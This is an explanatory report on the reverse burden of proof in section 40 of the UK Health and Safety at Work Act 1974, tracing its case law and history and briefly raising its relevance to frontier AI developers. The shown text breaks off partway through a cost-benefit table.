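# The reverse burden of proof in section 40 of the UK Health and Safety at Work Act, and what it offers frontier AI regulation

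## What does section 40 say, and what do its terms mean?

Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a business prosecuted in Britain for failing to keep people reasonably safe must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Normally in a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt, and a defendant who proves nothing still goes free if the jury has a reasonable doubt. Lawyers call an exception like section 40 a reverse burden of proof. The rule developed around workplaces such as factories and building sites, but it is also relevant to whether companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) should have to prove that they could not reasonably have made those models safer.

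### How the 1974 Act works

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act) is the main UK statute on safety at work. It covers Great Britain, but Scotland has its own courts and criminal procedure, so this report describes the law of England and Wales. The Act begins with a few very broad duties, known as the general duties, and the rest of the Act builds on them. Ministers can add detailed regulations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can approve codes of practice, and inspectors can order a business to improve or to stop a dangerous activity.

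Of the general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the Act, those in sections 2 and 3 matter most here. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. That includes providing safe equipment and systems of work, training and supervision, and a safe workplace. Under section 3, an employer must also run its business so that other people it may affect, such as contractors, customers or passers-by, are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 4 places duties on whoever controls work premises. Section 6 places duties on those who design, make, import or supply equipment and substances for use at work, including a duty to do the testing that safety requires.

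The duty-holder (the person or company that owes the duty) has to work out the precautions for itself, because these duties don't specify which guard to fit or how wide to make a walkway. So at trial there is often no list of required steps, and the argument is about what else the duty-holder could have done.

Failing in one of these duties is a crime under section 33 of the 1974 Act. HSE's *Health and safety law (criminal law)* explains that this is true even if nobody is hurt. The usual penalty is a fine, but since the law changed in 2008, individuals can also go to prison.

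Under section 37, if a company commits the offence and a director or manager consented to it, connived at it or brought it about through neglect, that person is guilty too. The prosecution has to prove the consent, connivance or neglect, and section 40 does not shift that burden. But the director's guilt also depends on the company's guilt, and a jury may have convicted the company only because the company failed to prove that it could have done no more. The reverse burden can therefore contribute indirectly to a director's conviction.

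### What the section requires, part by part

The whole of section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is a single long sentence. It covers three kinds of duty, and for each one it sets out what "the accused" must prove:

- Where the duty was to do something so far as is practicable, the accused must prove that doing more was not practicable.
- Where the duty was to do something so far as is reasonably practicable, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.
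- Where the duty was to use the best practicable means, the accused must prove that no better practicable means existed than the one it used.

Most of the cases concern "reasonably practicable", because sections 2 and 3 use that phrase. "Practicable" on its own is stricter. According to HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for people preparing prosecutions, it requires a duty-holder to take any measure that current knowledge and invention allow, whatever the cost. Section 5, on harmful emissions into the air, used "best practicable means". Its repeal took effect in England and Wales in 1996, and none of the remaining general duties uses the phrase.

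The starting point in every case is what the defendant did. A company can show the jury its safety budget, its training records and its competitors' practices, and these may help. But even if they show that it did a lot, it must still persuade the jury that any further step would have been more than the law could require.

Section 40 applies only to duties that contain one of the three phrases, and some of the Act's duties contain none. For instance, an employer must draw up a written safety policy, without any "so far as" qualification. More importantly, section 40 does not apply to section 7, which requires employees to take reasonable care for themselves and others. HSE treats reasonable care as distinct from reasonable practicability. If prosecutors charge both an employer and a worker over an injury, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, but the prosecution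 must prove that the worker did not take reasonable care.

Section 40 applies only in proceedings for an offence, which means criminal proceedings. The reverse burden therefore helps the state to convict, but it does not directly help an injured person who wants compensation. Section 47 bars that person from suing for breach of the general duties, so they must rely on some other ground, such as negligence.

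### Reasonably practicable

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable", its most important phrase. The usual definition comes from a civil case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A widow sued the Board, which ran the coal mines, after part of the side of an underground road collapsed and killed her husband, a colliery timberman.

According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)*, the Coal Mines Act 1911, then in force, gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the rock had looked sound and that propping up every road in every mine would cost too much, but it lost. More than half of the roads already had artificial support, and the Board's officials had never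 considered whether this one should have it too.

Lord Justice Asquith said in the case that an owner should weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may skip the precaution only if the sacrifice is so grossly disproportionate that the risk is insignificant beside it. The owner must do this weighing before the accident.

Under the *Edwards* test, a firm can leave out a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a barrier would cost £20,000 and prevent harm worth £15,000. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour leaving it out, but under *Edwards* the firm probably has to build it, because the cost is only moderately higher than the benefit. If the barrier cost £2 million for the same benefit, the firm would not have to build it. Asquith gave no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross.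 A struggling firm also cannot argue that it was unable to afford a precaution, because the Court of Appeal held in *R v Howe and Son*, a later case on sentencing, that a company's size and finances do not change how much care it owes.

Not everyone accepts this test. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers writing for safety professionals, note that Asquith did not need it to decide the case, since he had too little evidence about either the risk or the cost. They add that when the House of Lords considered the same phrase a few years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, none of the judges spoke of gross disproportion, and three preferred an older case that asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate. In 2011 a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" in another civil case, about deafness from factory noise. The objection has force as legal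 history, but it has not changed what HSE asks of businesses, and HSE's guide for prosecutions still uses gross disproportion.

Elliott and Appleby also want a more lenient test in criminal cases than in civil ones, because the prosecution must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. They suggest that failing to take a precaution should be a crime only if the precaution would have cost less than about £0.5 million for each death prevented, compared with £1.5 million for civil liability. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with section 40, because reasonable practicability is the one issue that the prosecution does not have to prove.

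The test also makes the burden harder to meet, because a defendant has to prove that the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk, not just somewhat too high.

### Two burdens and two standards

"Burden of proof" can mean two different things in a criminal court, and the difference decides how much section 40 matters.

A legal burden (also called the persuasive burden) is the obligation to prove a disputed fact or lose on that issue. The jury decides at the end of the trial whether a party has met it. An evidential burden is much lighter. The party only has to point to enough evidence for the issue to be considered, and the judge decides during the trial whether there is enough. If there is, the other side must then disprove the point. For example, once there is some evidence that the accused acted in self-defence, the prosecution must prove that they did not.

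The standard of proof depends on who bears the legal burden. The prosecution must prove a point beyond reasonable doubt, which judges now usually explain to juries as being sure. A defendant only has to prove a point on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil claim, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

Section 40 clearly places a burden on the accused but does not specify whether that burden is evidential, legal or both, as Green notes in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (2021). The Court of Appeal settled this in *R v Davies* (2002), holding that the burden is legal.

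### Three juries

For example, a warehouse company lets forklift trucks share a yard with visiting delivery drivers. A forklift hits a driver, and the company stands trial under section 3. The prosecution has made the jury sure that the company exposed drivers to a risk. The jury must still decide whether it was reasonably practicable for the company to do more, such as building a separate walkway.

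Three hypothetical juries have heard the evidence and reached different views, though the members of each jury agree with one another. The first jury thinks there is a 30% chance that the company could reasonably have done more, the second 60% and the third 97%. To meet an evidential burden, the company has called an engineer to say that a walkway would not have fitted, which is enough to raise the issue.

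| Chance that more was reasonably practicable | Burden on the prosecution | Evidential burden on the company | Reverse burden (section 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 60% | Not guilty | Not guilty | **Guilty** |
| 97% | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The first jury acquits whichever rule applies. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the company could not reasonably have done more, so the company has proved its point on the balance of probabilities. The third jury is almost certain that the company could reasonably have done more, so it convicts under any of the rules.

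Only the 60% jury's verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. It suspects that a walkway was feasible but is nowhere near sure, so it would acquit if the prosecution had to prove the point. Under section 40, it must instead ask whether the company has shown that doing more was probably *not* reasonably practicable. The jury puts the chance of that at only 40%, so it convicts. In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal acknowledged the worry that a defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists", and it quoted the passage again in *R v AH Ltd* (2021).

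The same goes for any jury between 50% and the point at which it would be sure. A jury at exactly 50% also convicts, because a tie means the company has not proved its case.

The two middle columns match because the company raised the issue. If there had been no evidence on the point, a company with an evidential burden would have lost on it before all three juries. Once there is some real evidence, the prosecution has the same burden of proof as it would if the company had none.

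The percentages are only an aid to thought, and no judge would give them to a jury. English courts put no number on being sure. Under the Crown Court Compendium, which Brasoveanu (2026) describes as judges' main reference when they draft directions, judges should tell the jury that the prosecution must make them sure of guilt. Bond Solon, a legal training company, quotes the wording. Zander, in *Reasonable doubt?*, says the formula has hardly changed in nearly 80 years, and wants an expert committee to look at whether jurors need more help with it.

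*Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports a survey that found a serious risk of jurors taking "sure" to mean "absolutely certain". If the prosecution had to prove that it was reasonably practicable for the defendant to do more, a jury with that understanding might acquit even if it thought this 97% likely. Under section 40 it would still convict. The reverse burden therefore decides more verdicts when jurors demand more certainty from prosecutors.

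## Where did the rule come from?

Long before section 40 existed, some employers had to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. In the 1949 mining case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the wording of the statute fairly clearly placed that burden on the Board.

Other safety statutes were less clear, as Lord Reid explained in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967), a case in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Some statutes had an absolute duty in one section and a defence of impracticability in another. Others required a factory's occupier to do something "so far as reasonably practicable", or to take "all practicable steps". Lord Reid could often find no reason for the differences, and he said there had been much doubt about which side had to prove what.

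### The fall from the bales

On 18 May 1964, Alexander Nimmo was unloading bales of pulp from railway wagons for his employer, Alexander Cowan and Sons. He had to stand on the bales, and one of them tipped. He fell and fractured his skull and three ribs. He sued in the Scottish courts under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required every working place to be made and kept safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

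Nimmo's lawyers alleged that badly placed bales made the place where he had to work unsafe. They deliberately did not allege that Cowan could practicably have made it safe. The courts therefore had to decide whether the worker had to prove that this was practicable or the employer had to prove that it was not. If the worker had to prove it, the claim lacked an essential part and should be dismissed; otherwise, the claim was complete.

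Two Scottish courts dismissed the case. The House of Lords reversed them by three votes to two and sent it back to Scotland. No court had yet heard evidence about the bales when the Lords decided who had to prove practicability.

The point mattered to Cowan because it had a plausible defence on the facts. It did not control how the wagons were loaded, which was no doubt done by the firm that sold it the pulp. Lord Reid also explained that a worker who had to prove practicability would need to name a method of making the workplace safe, give the employer notice of it and support it with evidence. Without that burden, the worker could wait for the employer's witnesses and cross-examine them.

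### Why a claim for compensation settled a criminal question

A breach of section 29(1) was a crime as well as a ground for compensation, so Lord Reid started with what a prosecutor would have to prove. He reasoned that an injured worker, who could win only by showing a breach, had to prove every essential ingredient of the offence. The standard of proof was lower in a civil claim, but he saw no reason for the burden to fall on a different party. Lord Pearson, who was in the majority, also thought that the burdens should match.

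This is logical, but the same ruling has a much bigger effect in a criminal court. Both sides in a civil claim work to the balance of probabilities, so the burden decides the result only if the evidence ends up evenly balanced. The 60% jury in the warehouse example would therefore find against the company in a civil claim, whoever had the burden. In a prosecution, moving the burden to the defendant also lowers the standard of proof, so the same jury convicts only if the burden is on the company.

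Parliament later removed the link that Lord Reid relied on. Section 47 of the 1974 Act stops injured people from suing for breach of the general duties, so a rule that the courts developed in a compensation claim now applies to those duties only in prosecutions.

### The older rule about exceptions

Nimmo's side invoked an older principle that whoever relies on an exception must prove it. Someone accused of driving without a licence, for example, has to show that they had one. In Scotland, section 16(d) of the Summary Jurisdiction (Scotland) Act 1954 left the accused to prove any "exception, exemption, proviso, excuse, or qualification", and the prosecution did not have to offer any proof about it. In England, section 81 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1952 had the same effect in the magistrates' courts, which try less serious offences. Section 101 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 has since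 replaced it.

For a long time, who had to deal with an exception depended on where it appeared in the statute. Lord Justice Lawton traced the history in *R v Edwards* (1974), a Court of Appeal case about alcohol licensing, unrelated to the mining case of the same name. By the end of the 17th century, lawyers distinguished between a proviso, which the defendant had to raise, and an exception, which the prosecutor had to rule out. In the 18th century, Lord Mansfield treated a clause as an exception of this kind if it was in the part of the statute that created the offence.

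Lord Mansfield's test would have favoured Cowan, because "so far as is reasonably practicable" is in the same sentence as the duty. But courts had trouble applying the test even in the eighteenth century. The game laws banned people from keeping a gun unless they had one of about ten qualifications, and by 1800 the courts seem to have accepted that a person suing for a penalty did not have to prove that the defendant had none of them. The Scottish Act of 1954 then abandoned the test for summary trials, since section 16(d) applied whether or not the exception was in the same section as the offence.

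The judges in *Nimmo* then faced the harder question of whether "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualified the offence or was part of the offence itself.

### How the judges divided

Lord Reid thought reasonable practicability was part of the offence, and he drew an analogy with truancy. Under the Education (Scotland) Act 1946, a parent committed an offence if their child failed "without reasonable excuse" to attend school regularly. The 1954 Act came with model charges for prosecutors to copy, and the model for truancy included the words "without reasonable excuse". The charge would not have needed those words if excuses were only a matter for the defence. Lord Reid concluded that the offence was absence without a reasonable excuse, rather than absence alone. In the same way, he thought an unsafe workplace was an offence only if making it safe was reasonably practicable, and the prosecutor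 had to prove that too.

Lord Wilberforce also dissented, although he accepted the general rule about exceptions and called it "the orthodox principle".

Lord Guest, Lord Upjohn and Lord Pearson disagreed. In their view, once the worker or the prosecutor had proved that the workplace was unsafe, the employer had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to make it safe. Lord Griffiths later summarised the approach in the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v Hunt (Richard)*, saying that if an Act's wording does not clearly show who has the burden, a court should look at the harm the Act was meant to prevent and at how easily each side could prove the point.

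Both considerations helped Nimmo. The section was meant to keep workplaces safe, and it would protect workers less if they also had to prove what their employer could have done. The employer ran the factory, so it was better placed to know which precautions it had considered and what they would have cost. All five judges agreed, according to Lord Griffiths, that such considerations count when the wording is unclear, but they disagreed about how to read this section.

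I find the majority's reading more convincing as a guide to what Parliament wanted.

Lord Reid found only one model charge that matched the drafting of section 29, which is thin evidence. His complaint about haphazard drafting also weakens his case, because if nobody can explain why Parliament chose one form of words over another, the choice is little guide to who should have to prove the point. But his underlying argument was that an employer who could not reasonably have done more has not committed the offence at all. That argument does not depend on the truancy form, and defendants returned to it decades later.

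### From licences to drugs

*Nimmo* was a Scottish civil case about one section of one Act. In England, the statutory rule about exceptions covered only magistrates' courts, so it was unclear whether the same rule applied to jury trials in the Crown Court. *R v Edwards* settled the question in the spring of 1974, while the Health and Safety at Work Bill was before Parliament.

In October 1972, police watched Errington Edwards's premises in Brixton over several nights and counted 323 people going in, mostly after the pubs had closed. A few days later they raided the basement and found a bar and about 70 people, most of them drinking beer. A jury convicted Edwards of selling alcohol without a licence. The prosecution had called no evidence that he lacked one, and he appealed.

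Edwards's barrister argued that a defendant has to prove an exception only when the facts are "peculiarly within" the defendant's own knowledge, and that these facts were not, because the police could have checked the local licensing clerk's register. The Court of Appeal traced the phrase to a judgment of 1816 and doubted that it had ever been the test. If it had been, the court reasoned, someone would since have asked how to decide who knew what, and whether that was a matter for the judge or the jury. The court had found no such case in the century and a half since the judgment. It dismissed the appeal and held that Edwards had to prove that he had a licence, even though the police could have checked.

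In *Hunt*, decided in December 1986, the House of Lords approved *R v Edwards* but was more cautious about extending the rule. Police had found Richard Hunt with a powder containing morphine. The law exempted preparations containing very little morphine, and the prosecution had not proved how much was in the powder. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove the amount, so Hunt won. The amount was also easier for the prosecution to prove, since the police usually seize a suspected drug and have it analysed, while the defendant may have none left to test.

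*Hunt* confirmed that a statute can place a legal burden on a defendant by implication, and that the burden is the same in the magistrates' courts and the Crown Court. But Lord Griffiths warned that courts should be very slow to infer that Parliament meant to make defendants prove their innocence.

A licence is also much easier to prove than impracticability. Edwards needed one document, while an employer has to show that none of the further precautions the prosecution might plausibly suggest was reasonably practicable. If the 1974 Act had not mentioned the burden, an employer could have used Lord Griffiths's warning to argue that the prosecution should bear it.

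### Parliament makes it express

Section 40 of the 1974 Act reverses the burden of proof, but the idea does not seem to have come from the inquiry behind the Act. In 1970, the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually called the Robens Report, recommended a single Act that would begin with the basic duties of employers and employees. Michael Foot, the Employment Secretary, told MPs in April 1974 that the committee had examined "most of the matters" in the Bill (Hansard, 1974).

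The burden of proof on practicability was apparently not one of them. The Robens Report's appendix on case law distinguishes absolute duties from duties that depend on fault. It says that where fault matters, the prosecution must prove it in a criminal case and the claimant in a civil one. It gives "as far as is reasonably practicable" as a typical way of qualifying a duty. This account is hard to reconcile with *Nimmo*, which the House of Lords had decided five years earlier.

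The committee wanted to keep prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, with much higher fines, and to have inspectors deal with the rest by ordering improvements. It was not looking for easier convictions. Most breaches came from carelessness, oversight or inefficiency, and for these it thought prosecution "largely an irrelevancy". In 1970, factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine under the Factories Act was £40.

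Its closest proposal to section 40 was an automatic penalty for ignoring one of those orders, unless the employer could show that it had complied. But by then an inspector would have told the employer exactly what to do. Under section 40, an employer may have to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable even though nobody had told it which precautions to take.

The committee's main reform nevertheless made the question in *Nimmo* more important. A prosecutor enforcing a detailed rule can point to the missing guard on a machine, but under a broad duty somebody has to work out what the missing precaution was. *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022), a review by former HSE staff, describes the general duties as effectively turning the common law duty of care into criminal law. That may be true of what employers have to do, but the burden of proof is different, because someone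 who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

Section 40 soon met opposition. In February 1975, the Conservative MP Trevor Skeet asked whether the government would amend it so that the prosecution bore the burden of proof in criminal cases. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, said it would not (Hansard, 1975).

The first of Walker's two reasons was that Parliament had included the section "to put beyond doubt the burden of proof". So the government saw section 40 as confirming a rule. There was some doubt about that rule because *Nimmo* had been a three-to-two decision about a different Act, and *R v Edwards* was less than a year old and concerned licences.

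His second reason was that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because their statutory duty required it. This fits the rule in the 1949 mining case that the weighing must come before any accident. A firm that did the weighing and kept a record can therefore meet the burden fairly easily, but one that never considered the hazard has to build its case afterwards, as the Coal Board tried to do.

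## What must each side prove in a health and safety trial?

The jury in a trial under section 2 or 3 has two questions to answer. The prosecution bears the burden of proof on the first, and the defendant bears it on the second. In March 2017, a judge in Preston put these questions to the jury trying Electricity North West, which runs the region's power network. One of its linesmen, John Flowers, had fallen to his death while clearing ivy from a wooden pole. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Electricity North West Ltd* (2018), the judge first asked whether the prosecution had proved that the company exposed its employees to a material risk. If not, the company was not guilty. If so, the jury had to decide whether the company had shown that further precautions were probably not reasonably practicable.

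A reasonable doubt about whether there was a risk is therefore enough for the company to win, but a reasonable doubt about whether it took sufficient precautions is not. Several of the leading cases are about whether a given argument concerns the risk or the precautions.

### Proving the risk

The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty. Under section 2, it must show that the defendant was an employer and that the people at risk were its employees, at work. Under section 3, it must show that the defendant was an employer and that the way it ran its business could affect other people. Several companies can owe duties over the same piece of work, and none can delegate its duty to another, as Local Government Lawyer explains.

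The next element is the risk, and the leading case on it is *R v Chargot Ltd*. On 10 January 2003, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck up a ramp on a building site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw it happen. Investigators found various shortcomings but never established the precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*, a law firm's note on the case. A jury convicted Riley's employer, Chargot, and the main contractor, Ruttle Contracting. It also convicted George Ruttle, a director of Chargot who ran Ruttle Contracting.

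All three appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that breached the duty, which is hard when nobody knows why a truck overturned.

In December 2008 the House of Lords dismissed the appeals and approved *Davies*. Lord Hope said that sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result, people's safety, rather than a particular way of achieving it. The prosecution therefore only has to prove that the defendant did not achieve the result. Under section 40, the defendant then has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Sections 4 to 6 set out more particular measures, so under those sections the prosecution must identify what the defendant failed to do.

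Lord Hope thought that when someone is injured at work, the facts usually "speak for themselves", because there would have been no accident if the employer had kept that person safe. If nobody has been hurt, the prosecution has to identify the risk and prove it with evidence. Even after an injury, the prosecution may have to do more than point to it.

*Chargot* makes section 40 much more demanding for defendants, because prosecutors don't have to name the missing precaution. If they did, the defendant would only have to show that this one precaution was not reasonably practicable. Instead, the defendant has to deal with every precaution a jury might think of.

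The Court of Appeal applied the ruling a year later in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). A nine-year-old boy at his grandparents' flats had reached through the gap beside a pair of electric gates and pressed the exit button. The gates opened and crushed him. EGS, a small firm, had installed the electrical parts. The trial judge stopped the section 3 charge at the end of the prosecution's evidence because he thought the prosecution had to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the risk and that the firm's conduct was linked to the accident.

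The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to show neither. The gap was wide enough for a child to reach the button, and a child had died doing so, which was enough for the case to go to the jury. A witness from the trade had accepted that putting the button there was common practice, and a government specialist had agreed that no standard forbade it. EGS could still use those points to help prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

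### How much notice the defendant gets

A defendant who has to prove a negative needs to know roughly what the argument will be about. The Criminal Procedure Rules require a charge to include enough detail to make the allegation clear. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2022), the test for charges under sections 2 and 3 in *Chargot* was fair notice, which the prosecution met by stating in the charge that the risks came from the driving or use of dumper trucks.

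Prosecutors still draft charges in general terms. In November 2026, Wessex Water pleaded guilty over an explosion that killed four men at its Avonmouth sewage works in 2020. One of the charges, which HSE published, accused the company of failing to keep its employees safe "in relation to the risks arising from its use and operation of silos". The charge covered almost eight years and did not name any precaution the company had failed to take.

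The prosecution must give more detail if it relies on particular faults. Lord Hope's example was an earlier case against the Science Museum, whose air conditioning contained dangerous bacteria. The prosecution needed to prove only that there were enough bacteria to put the public at risk, but it also alleged poor cleaning, water treatment and monitoring, and listed all three in the charge. Lord Hope said that fairness required it to list them once it chose to lead evidence about them. 2 Hare Court sees a tension between this and *Chargot* itself, where Lord Hope seemed content for the alleged failures to appear only in a separate summary of the case.

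Since no particular failure is part of the offence, jurors do not have to agree on what the company should have done. Six might think the ramp was too steep and the other six that the driver needed more training, and they could still convict. The prosecution faces a stricter rule when it charges an individual worker under section 7. In *R v Beckingham* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal by a council employee convicted after an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease killed seven people. The prosecution had alleged ten failings, and the judge had not told the jurors that they must all be sure of at least one of them.

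### Which risks count

Almost any activity could hurt someone, so in *R v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal set a lower limit on what counts as a "risk". A pupil at a small school lost his footing on a step between two playgrounds while no teacher was supervising him, and later died. The jury convicted the headmaster under section 3, but the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the boy to a real risk, as opposed to the ordinary hazards of a child's day.

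In *Chargot*, Lord Hope called *Porter* exceptional but approved the principle that the Act does not cover risks that are "trivial or fanciful". *Porter* also shows the limits of the remark that the facts speak for themselves, because even a terrible accident did not prove that there had been a risk of the kind the Act covers.

It is less clear whether the prosecution must prove that anyone could have foreseen the danger. Lord Hope described a material risk as one that any reasonable person "would appreciate and take steps to guard against". The trial judge in *EGS* thought the prosecution had to prove this. The Court of Appeal disagreed and treated it only as a helpful way of deciding whether a risk is more than trivial.

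The Supreme Court then took a different approach in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the factory deafness case in which Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test. The claimants had worked in knitting factories where the noise was mostly below 90 decibels, the limit in a government code of 1972. They sued under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, the section Alexander Nimmo had relied on. By three votes to two, the court held that whether a workplace is "safe" depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. Employers with ordinary knowledge could therefore rely on the code until the late 1980s, even though the noise was damaging some workers' hearing.

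This affects who bears the burden of proof as well as the outcome. If a place is unsafe only when people at the time could have recognised the danger, the worker has to prove that the danger was recognisable. If the state of knowledge matters only to reasonable practicability, the employer has to prove that the danger was not recognisable.

*Baker* was a civil case about an older Act. Later in 2011, the Court of Appeal dealt with the same point under the 1974 Act in *R v Tangerine Confectionery*, where it rejected appeals by Tangerine and the waste company Veolia. A worker at Tangerine's sweet factory had died after becoming trapped in a machine for making jelly beans. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that the foreseeability of danger is relevant to whether a risk exists at all. But the prosecution does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the actual accident, or that the company's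 breach caused it. He also said that employers have to think about dangers that are not obvious, and *Risky business* (New Law Journal, 2011) highlighted this point.

Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) expressed the hope that this would settle most of the arguments, and for most workplaces it probably has. Everyone knows that machinery crushes people and that people fall off roofs, so a jury will rarely doubt that the danger was foreseeable, even if the particular accident was bizarre. *EGS* and *Tangerine* are harder to reconcile when nobody knew of the danger at the time. Under *Tangerine*, the defendant could say that there was no risk in the legal sense, and the prosecution would have to prove otherwise. *EGS* suggests that the defendant would instead have to prove its ignorance was reasonable.

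### Proving that nothing more was reasonably practicable

Once the prosecution has proved a real risk, the defendant has to justify what it did. *R v HTM Ltd* is one of the few well-documented cases in which a company won by justifying its conduct. CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined* covers the case from the accident to the verdict.

In January 2002, two experienced men working for Hatton Traffic Management (HTM) had to move a mobile lighting tower away from roadworks. The accepted method was to lower the lights first, but the men moved the tower with its lights still raised. It touched overhead power lines, and both men died. Neither the prosecution nor the defence could explain why they hadn't lowered the lights. They were not in a hurry, and dragging a raised tower weighing three-quarters of a tonne was harder than lowering it and driving it away.

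HTM argued that it had trained the men about power lines and that the tower carried warning signs, so it could not have foreseen that they would ignore both. Just before the trial, the prosecution replied that foreseeability was irrelevant. It also relied on a 1999 regulation under which an employee's act or default gives the employer no defence.

The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in 2006. The size of the risk in the *Edwards* test depends partly on how likely the harm is, and a jury can't judge that likelihood without asking what the employer could have foreseen. The regulation did not apply, because the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" limit the duty itself and are not a defence to breaking it. Lord Reid had said something close to this in *Nimmo*, although section 40 still leaves the employer to prove the point.

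HTM's trial began in July 2007 and soon stopped, because the company asked what the prosecution thought it should have done and the judge agreed that it was entitled to know. At the second trial in early 2008, the judge approached the issue through four factors:

- whether there was an appreciable risk to employees;
- how often that risk was likely to arise;
- what the company had already done about it;
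- how effective and costly any further measures would have been.

The jury acquitted HTM unanimously. The House of Lords decided *Chargot* ten months later, and after that a company could not count on getting a list of precautions like the one HTM's judge had ordered.

A defendant's evidence usually has to address those four factors. A risk assessment written before the accident is often the most useful document, because it shows that the firm weighed the risk against the precautions when *Edwards* required it. It can also badly damage the defence if it recommended a guard that the firm never bought. Training and supervision records matter because a written safety procedure is little use if nobody taught it or checked that people followed it. Engineers and other experts can testify about whether a further precaution would have worked and what it would have cost.

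Following industry standards helps a defendant but doesn't settle the case. If every competitor worked the same way, a jury may accept that doing better was not reasonably practicable, or it may conclude that the whole trade was careless. Precautions added after an accident can also make the defence harder. After a worker injured his fingers in a planing machine in 2024, Bed Down, a maker of animal bedding, fitted switches that stop the machine when someone opens its doors. Bed Down pleaded guilty to breaking a regulation on machinery, so no jury considered the switches. But a company that contests a similar case has to explain why a precaution it could fit after the accident was not reasonably practicable before.

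In practice, the prosecution usually doesn't leave all this to the defendant. HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence of practicable precautions as part of their own case, which it calls "advance rebuttal", because they may not get another chance once that case closes. HSE no longer uses the public version of the guide containing this advice, according to the prosecution inspectorate's *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (HMCPSI, 2025), but its staff have a revised internal version. The advice makes sense because a jury that has heard about a guard that would have cost £500 will find it easier to reject a defence. Most defendants will also learn which precautions they have to answer, even though *Chargot* does not entitle them to a full list.

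### When an employee makes a mistake

HTM's employees acted inexplicably. Employees much more often forget a step or take a shortcut, and the courts have had to decide when that makes the employer guilty of a crime.

In *R v Gateway Foodmarkets* (1997), the Court of Appeal took a strict approach. The lift at one of the company's supermarkets kept failing, and the manager regularly fixed it himself, without head office's authorisation or knowledge. He died when he fell through a trap door that contractors had left open in the lift control room. The court upheld Gateway's conviction. The company was in breach unless all reasonable precautions had been taken "by the company or on its behalf", so a failure by store management counted against it. As Albion Chambers' *Health & Safety bulletin* (2010) explains, the court left open what would happen if the only person at fault was a junior employee.

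In *R v Nelson Group Services (Maintenance) Ltd*, reported in 1999, a gas fitter had left a fitting in a customer's home in a dangerous state. The Court of Appeal held that one careless act by the person doing the job does not stop the employer from relying on section 40. If the company can prove that it chose a competent fitter, trained him properly, gave him a safe system of work and supervised him adequately, it may have done everything reasonably practicable even though he made the mistake.

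The fitter's carelessness therefore does not settle the case. An employer has to expect ordinary human error and plan for it, particularly where a shortcut saves time or effort. It will struggle to argue that a lapse was isolated if its supervisors had seen similar lapses before.

### Approved codes of practice

Section 17 of the 1974 Act also helps the prosecution. HSE's approved codes of practice give practical advice on meeting a legal requirement. Failing to follow a code is not itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that the defendant did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matter that part covers as proved, unless the defendant shows that it met the requirement in some other way.

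HSE's code on legionella bacteria, for example, calls for a written scheme for controlling the risk from a water system. A hotel without one could still defend itself by showing that it controlled the bacteria equally well by another method, but it would have to produce the evidence.

By its wording, section 17 only covers matters the prosecution has to prove, and under section 40 reasonable practicability isn't one of them. So the section formally adds most in cases about duties that aren't limited to what is reasonably practicable. An approved code is still powerful evidence in any trial, because a company will find it hard to argue that a precaution was unreasonable when the regulator has recommended it to the whole industry. Codes also help defendants by giving them something definite to prove, since HSE tells businesses that following one is normally enough to comply with the law on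 the specific matters it covers.

### Putting a price on a precaution

Most defendants argue about cost in general terms, but companies that run chemical plants, pipelines and other major hazards often calculate it. HSE publishes the approach its inspectors use, but does not expect the average business to look at it.

HSE's checklist for these calculations has long included the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's remaining life, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. To find the benefit of removing the risk completely, HSE multiplies each kind of harm by its value and by that chance:

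| Harm | People affected | Value of preventing each case (2003 prices) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
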